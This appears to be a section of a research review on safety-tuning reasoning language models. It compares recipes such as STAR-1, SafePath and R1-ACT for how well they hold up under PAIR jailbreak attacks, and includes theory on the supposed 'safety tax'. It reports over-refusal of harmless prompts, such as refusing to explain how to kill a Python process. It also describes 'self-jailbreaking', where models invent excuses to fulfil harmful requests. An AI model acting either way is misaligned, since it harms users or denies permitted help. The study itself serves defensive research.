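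### Traces that hesitate

The text of the refusals helps to explain why some recipes fail under attack. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model look for five risky patterns in the traces that R1 wrote without special instructions:

- The trace never recognizes that the request is harmful.
- It considers fulfilling the harmful core of the request.
- It rejects the core but considers going along with the framing, such as a role the user wants the model to play.
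- It includes harmful details while explaining the danger.
- It reaches a conclusion that the final answer contradicts.

Reasoning traces that hesitated over the framing passed the safety filter and kept the trained models easy to attack. These traces contain nothing dangerous themselves, but they probably teach a model to comply in part, and under attack a partial answer can turn into a harmful one.

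Filtering out every risky trace would have left only 6.6% of the data, so they changed R1's instructions instead. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

| Instructions to R1 | Reasoning | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.8 | 36.5 | 76 | 2.0 |
| None | 64.0 | 10.5 | 63 | 1.9 |
| Refuse obvious risks | 65.1 | 1.5 | 26 | 5.5 |
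| Refuse at once, whatever the framing | 62.7 | 1.0 | 13 | 7.5 |

Traces written without instructions caused little loss of reasoning and no extra over-refusal, but gave little protection under attack. Telling R1 to refuse obvious risks removed most of the remaining harmful answers without lowering average reasoning accuracy. The strictest instructions again halved the harmful score under attack, but reasoning fell by about two points and over-refusal rose by two.

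### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

In all of these tests, the request states the harmful aim, even if in disguise. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that made OPSA, tested what happens when the aim becomes clear only after the model combines scattered pieces of information. Their paper, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two safety-tuned versions, one trained on STAR-1 and the other with SafePath. SafePath (*SAFEPATH*, 2025) trains a model to begin its thinking with an eight-token safety phrase when a request is harmful, and leaves the rest of the trace alone.

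| Model | Unsafe, aim stated directly | Unsafe, aim inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| After STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |
| After SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |

Both recipes eliminated unsafe responses to direct requests. When the STAR-1 model had to infer the harmful aim, 45% of its responses were still unsafe. These figures may understate the problem, because a response that misses the aim counts as safe. A more capable model could work out the aim more often and so have more chances to act on it.

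The SafePath model scored 27 points higher on safety than the STAR-1 model. It also refused harmless prompts more often, but only by five points, which seems too small a difference to explain the safety gap. SafePath may do better because its opening phrase prompts the model to consider safety and then leaves it free to reason about the request, whereas STAR-1 trains the model to imitate complete refusals.

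The STAR-1 model refused more than a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but carried out almost half of the harmful tasks it had to piece together. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on how a request is worded, and a high safety rate on plainly worded requests can hide this.

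## Whether refusing and reasoning conflict in principle

When researchers say that safety costs reasoning ability, they may mean any of three things:

- Any model has to give up some reasoning ability in order to refuse.
- Training a finished reasoning model to refuse usually costs it some reasoning ability.
- Certain recipes damage the model, and a gentler recipe would have restored the same refusals without the damage.

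To show that learning to refuse must weaken every model's reasoning, researchers would need a proof, or a long record of failures in which even training on both skills at once weakened reasoning. One model that reasons well and refuses reliably would be strong evidence against that claim. QwQ-32B-Preview comes close, since it responded safely to 97.1% of StrongREJECT's requests and reasoned well enough for NovaSky to use it as a teacher. But nobody knows how well QwQ would reason if it had never learned to refuse, so every test could miss a small loss in reasoning.

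The claim about finished reasoning models needs less support. Reasoning losses would have to persist across many models after researchers had chosen the training settings carefully. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax by comparing one model before and after tuning, so it can reveal a loss of this kind but can't show that every model must have one. If the training recipe causes the loss, two recipes should be able to make a model equally safe while weakening its reasoning by very different amounts.

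### Refusals that are already there

Several experiments suggest that reasoning models already have most of the ability to refuse. Safety tuning might well weaken other abilities if it had to build this one from nothing.

Jiang and colleagues changed how long the R1-Distill models think, without any training. They started each response with an empty thinking trace, so that the models skipped thinking, or with a one-sentence trace about being able to answer without much thought. They also forced the models to think for longer than usual. The table shows safety rates on StrongREJECT.

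| R1-Distill model | Normal thinking | No thinking | One sentence | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

Skipping the reasoning trace raised the 7B model's safety rate by 63 points. Some of that gain may be because the judge had no trace to rate as unsafe, but only 22.4% of the R1 models' responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, too few to explain all of it. Extended thinking also made every model safer, so thinking doesn't always make a model less likely to refuse.

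It's less clear that the 7B model's refusals survived reasoning training. The model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics. Cho, Song and colleagues found in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this base model gave harmful responses to 62.6% of a sample of BeaverTails requests. The distilled model may instead have learned to refuse from the quarter of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples that were not reasoning problems.

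s1.1-7B is a better test because it started from an instruction-tuned model. The ten examples that Xie and colleagues used raised its average safety rate from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. So few examples can't cover all the kinds of harm in the tests, so the model must have drawn on something it already knew. A rank-1 LoRA update is also enough to restore refusals, which suggests that the necessary change is small.

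Still, the models trained on ten examples also refused many harmless requests that sound dangerous, so their refusals may not have depended on actual harm. Xie and colleagues did not try the same ten examples on a model that had never learned to refuse. They also published no reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so the experiment shows that refusals are easy to restore, but not whether restoring them this way makes reasoning worse.

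### Asking the model to judge first

The R1-ACT dataset is based on the same idea. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning models can recognize harmful requests but fail to use that knowledge while solving the problem. In its tests, two R1-Distill models distinguished 50 harmful requests from 50 harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models did.

They then put an instruction before every request, asking the model to decide whether it was harmful before responding. Across the two R1-Distill models and their SafeChain versions, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 77% to 47%. Average reasoning accuracy was 62% before and 63% after, although one model gained several points and another lost several, mostly because of their AIME scores. The instruction couldn't have damaged the models' weights because it didn't change them, but it wasn't enough on its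 own, since the models still complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

The training set therefore puts the judgment in the thinking trace, between understanding the request and solving it. The researchers trained four R1-Distill models using LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Training the 8B model took 90 minutes on one graphics card. On average, compliance with harmful requests fell from 77% to 12%, while reasoning accuracy fell by a quarter of a point. When Xie and colleagues used the same dataset to fully fine-tune s1.1-7B at five times that learning rate, reasoning accuracy fell by 37 points. The models differ too, but such different losses mean that refusing doesn't lower reasoning accuracy by a fixed amount.

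### How models talk themselves into complying

In their ICLR 2026 paper, Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for a model recognizing that a request is harmful and then inventing an excuse to comply.

Nine reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of requests on StrongREJECT, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were built from. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, found excuses in the thinking traces behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so excuses explain only part of the problem. The usual excuses did not appear in s1.1's training data, so the model didn't simply copy them.

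Yong and Bach also found two directions in s1.1-7B's internal activity, one that tracks willingness to comply and another that tracks how harmful the request seems. In 102 cases they had checked by hand, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 after an excuse and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, both measures barely moved. Pushing the activity back towards "harmful" after an excuse made the model refuse more often, so it could still be made to refuse partway through the trace.

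Retraining s1.1-7B with 50 STAR-1 examples mixed into its 1,000 reasoning examples cut harmful answers from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, with no loss on GPQA or MATH-500. The model learned to reason and kept its refusals in a single training run, which is evidence against the view that one skill must displace the other. However, two reasoning benchmarks on one 7B model can't rule out a loss of a few points.

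About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse, followed by a refusal. The compliance measure had fallen, so training seems to have made the model less likely to act on its excuses, but not to have eliminated them.

All this fits the idea that refusing is partly separate from the rest of what a model does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, finds support for that idea in studies that traced refusals to particular components of some models. It also warns that these findings don't mean safety as a whole is a filter added on top, or prove that reasoning is untouched.

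### When the trigger cuts thinking short

Teaching a model to cut its thinking short can lower its reasoning scores, even when the model already knows how to refuse. Experiments by In and colleagues tested something close to this by removing parts of their recipe. Compliance is the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, and the XSTest columns show the share of harmless prompts it answered.

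| Training | Compliance, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | XSTest, 7B | Compliance, 8B | Reasoning, 8B | XSTest, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 72.6 | 99.6 | 79.4 | 58.1 | 99.6 |
| Refusals without the judgment step | 3.3 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 2.1 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| Refusals with the judgment step | 4.1 | 69.8 | 22.4 | 7.8 | 58.7 | 25.2 |
| Full recipe, with 100 harmless examples | 17.1 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 9.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 |

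Training on refusals alone lowered the 7B model's reasoning accuracy by 17 points. Adding the reasoning structure cut the loss to three points, with almost the same compliance. If safety itself had caused the loss, two equally safe models should have lost similar amounts. The 8B model shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, losing four points with refusals alone and gaining slightly with the reasoning structure added.

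However, the judgment step did not make the models judge well. Without harmless examples, they answered only about a quarter of XSTest's harmless prompts. Even the finished 7B model refused to explain how to kill a Python process. It also accepted a request about making chlorine gas at home because the user said it was for educational purposes.

### What the theory of fine-tuning proves

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approach the conflict mathematically. They study the opposite order of training from most of the experiments on the safety tax: a model that already behaves safely learns a new task. In one version, the team keeps some safety data in the mix and minimizes

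task loss + λ × safety loss,

where λ sets how much weight safety gets. Let G be the amount by which the trained model's task loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. Chen and colleagues prove that

G ≤ λ Σₓ D(x) KL(s(x) ‖ t(x)).

The sum covers only prompts that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the probability of prompt x in the safety data, s(x) is the distribution of safe responses to it, and t(x) is the distribution of responses that the task requires. G is zero if no prompts overlap. If a tenth of the safety data overlaps with the task data, the divergence on those prompts is 2, and λ is 0.5, G is at most 0.1.

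Requests for bomb-making instructions and competition mathematics problems don't overlap, so the theorem implies that a team can train on both without any loss. This is nearly the reverse of what the paper's title suggests. An upper bound limits how large a loss can be but can't prove that any loss must occur.

The theorem can't settle the matter in the other direction either, because it assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that the model is flexible enough to respond correctly to each prompt, whatever it has learned to do with the others. Under these assumptions, refusals and mathematics never compete for the same weights, which is the competition that people who believe in an unavoidable tax have in mind. The theorem also requires the training data to include task data. When a team tunes a finished reasoning model on refusals alone, nothing in the training objective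 preserves its reasoning.

The overlap term does reflect one real conflict. A question about how a nerve agent works could appear in both a chemistry exam and a set of harmful requests, and a model can't both answer and refuse it. Conflicts like this could lower a score on GPQA, which includes chemistry and biology, but they can't explain a loss on AIME, which tests only math.

In the other version, the team uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safe model. Chen and colleagues show that the safety loss then rises by at most L × ε, where L is the steepest rate at which that loss can change nearby. The same argument applies to safety tuning a reasoning model. If the tuning moves the weights by at most ε, the reasoning loss rises by at most ε times the corresponding rate for that loss. Light training should therefore do little harm to reasoning, provided that a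 small move is enough to restore refusals.

They also derive a capability bound for this version, but it contains no ε. The bound can't hold when ε is very small, since a model whose weights can't change can't improve. The proof works only if ε is large enough to allow a step of a certain size.

Their experiments included no harmful requests, so they don't test refusals, and they didn't score reasoning either. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated these as the safety data. They then fine-tuned it on other instruction sets and measured training losses. Improving on the new task did make the model worse on the old one. As the theorem predicts, the smallest capability loss came from the dataset that overlapped least with the general instructions, a set of code edits.

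Evidence on real safety measures is mixed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports tests of SafeLoRA, a method that restricts weight updates to preserve safety. On two Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety and lowered accuracy with all four training sets, which looks like a trade-off. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, it lowered both.

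### Do better reasoners refuse less?

Huang and colleagues note that harmful scores rose with reasoning accuracy across their three reasoning models. If the two were unrelated, three models would still show this pattern by chance one time in six.

The R1-Distill family shows the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues tested five sizes before any safety tuning, and the smallest was worst and the largest best at both reasoning and safety. This shows that one model can be both better at reasoning and safer than another. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a model safer, because size probably improves both.

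Huang and colleagues' remark also concerns how reasoning training affects refusals, whereas the safety tax concerns how restoring refusals affects reasoning. But if the two skills conflicted in principle, improving either should weaken the other, so any method that improves reasoning should weaken refusals.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In a study published by Amazon, Cho and colleagues tested this prediction using reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for correct answers to mathematics or coding problems. They tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training. The rate of harmful responses fell by 3 points on average after reinforcement learning, but rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They conclude that the training method weakens refusals, not better reasoning itself.

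Results vary a good deal around the averages. The table shows some of the models before and after training, with the harmful rate measured on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

| Starting model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Reinforcement learning | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 | 26.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Reinforcement learning | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 | 62.6 → 52.6 |
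| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 77.2 → 76.2 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 14.3 → 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 81.6 → 82.2 | 13.3 → 16.7 | 9.9 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked solutions (OpenThinker) | 81.6 → 93.2 | 13.3 → 60.0 | 9.9 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked solutions (s1.1) | 81.6 → 91.6 | 13.3 → 53.3 | 9.9 → 50.3 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved reasoning in the two base models, but these rarely refused to begin with. The instruction-tuned models refused more often, and their reasoning barely improved. On AIME, the 32B model solved one more problem after reinforcement learning, while s1.1 solved 12 more. The study therefore has no case in which reinforcement learning greatly improved the reasoning of a model with strong refusals.

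The 32B model's refusals also weakened, with its harmful rate rising by 5.8 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. The overall average fell largely because of the mathematics base model, which had been very unsafe to begin with.

The two models trained on worked solutions, OpenThinker and s1.1, make a more informative comparison because they started from the same model. OpenThinker beat s1.1 on both mathematics tests and kept more of its refusals, giving harmful responses about half as often.

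Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of a line of reasoning r becomes

p*(r) = p(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

where p(r) is its probability before training, g(r) is its chance of earning the reward, β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A harmful request has no checkable answer, so every response earns the same reward and the probabilities stay as they were. More generally, safety doesn't change if a line of reasoning's chance of success is statistically independent of whether it is safe.

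This argument has the same gap as the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because it treats each prompt separately although one set of weights handles them all. By the same reasoning, imitating mathematics solutions should not change responses to harmful requests, but it did in s1.1. Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound for cases where independence fails, but it can be very loose. If the original model succeeds in half of its attempts at a problem and training leaves only the successful ones, the bound allows safety to change by 100 percentage points.

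Reinforcement learning can also weaken refusals. One of the nine models in Yong and Bach's study, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, was trained only by reinforcement learning, on 47,000 mathematics problems. It too gave harmful answers to at least 60% of StrongREJECT's requests, compared with under 5% for its starting model.
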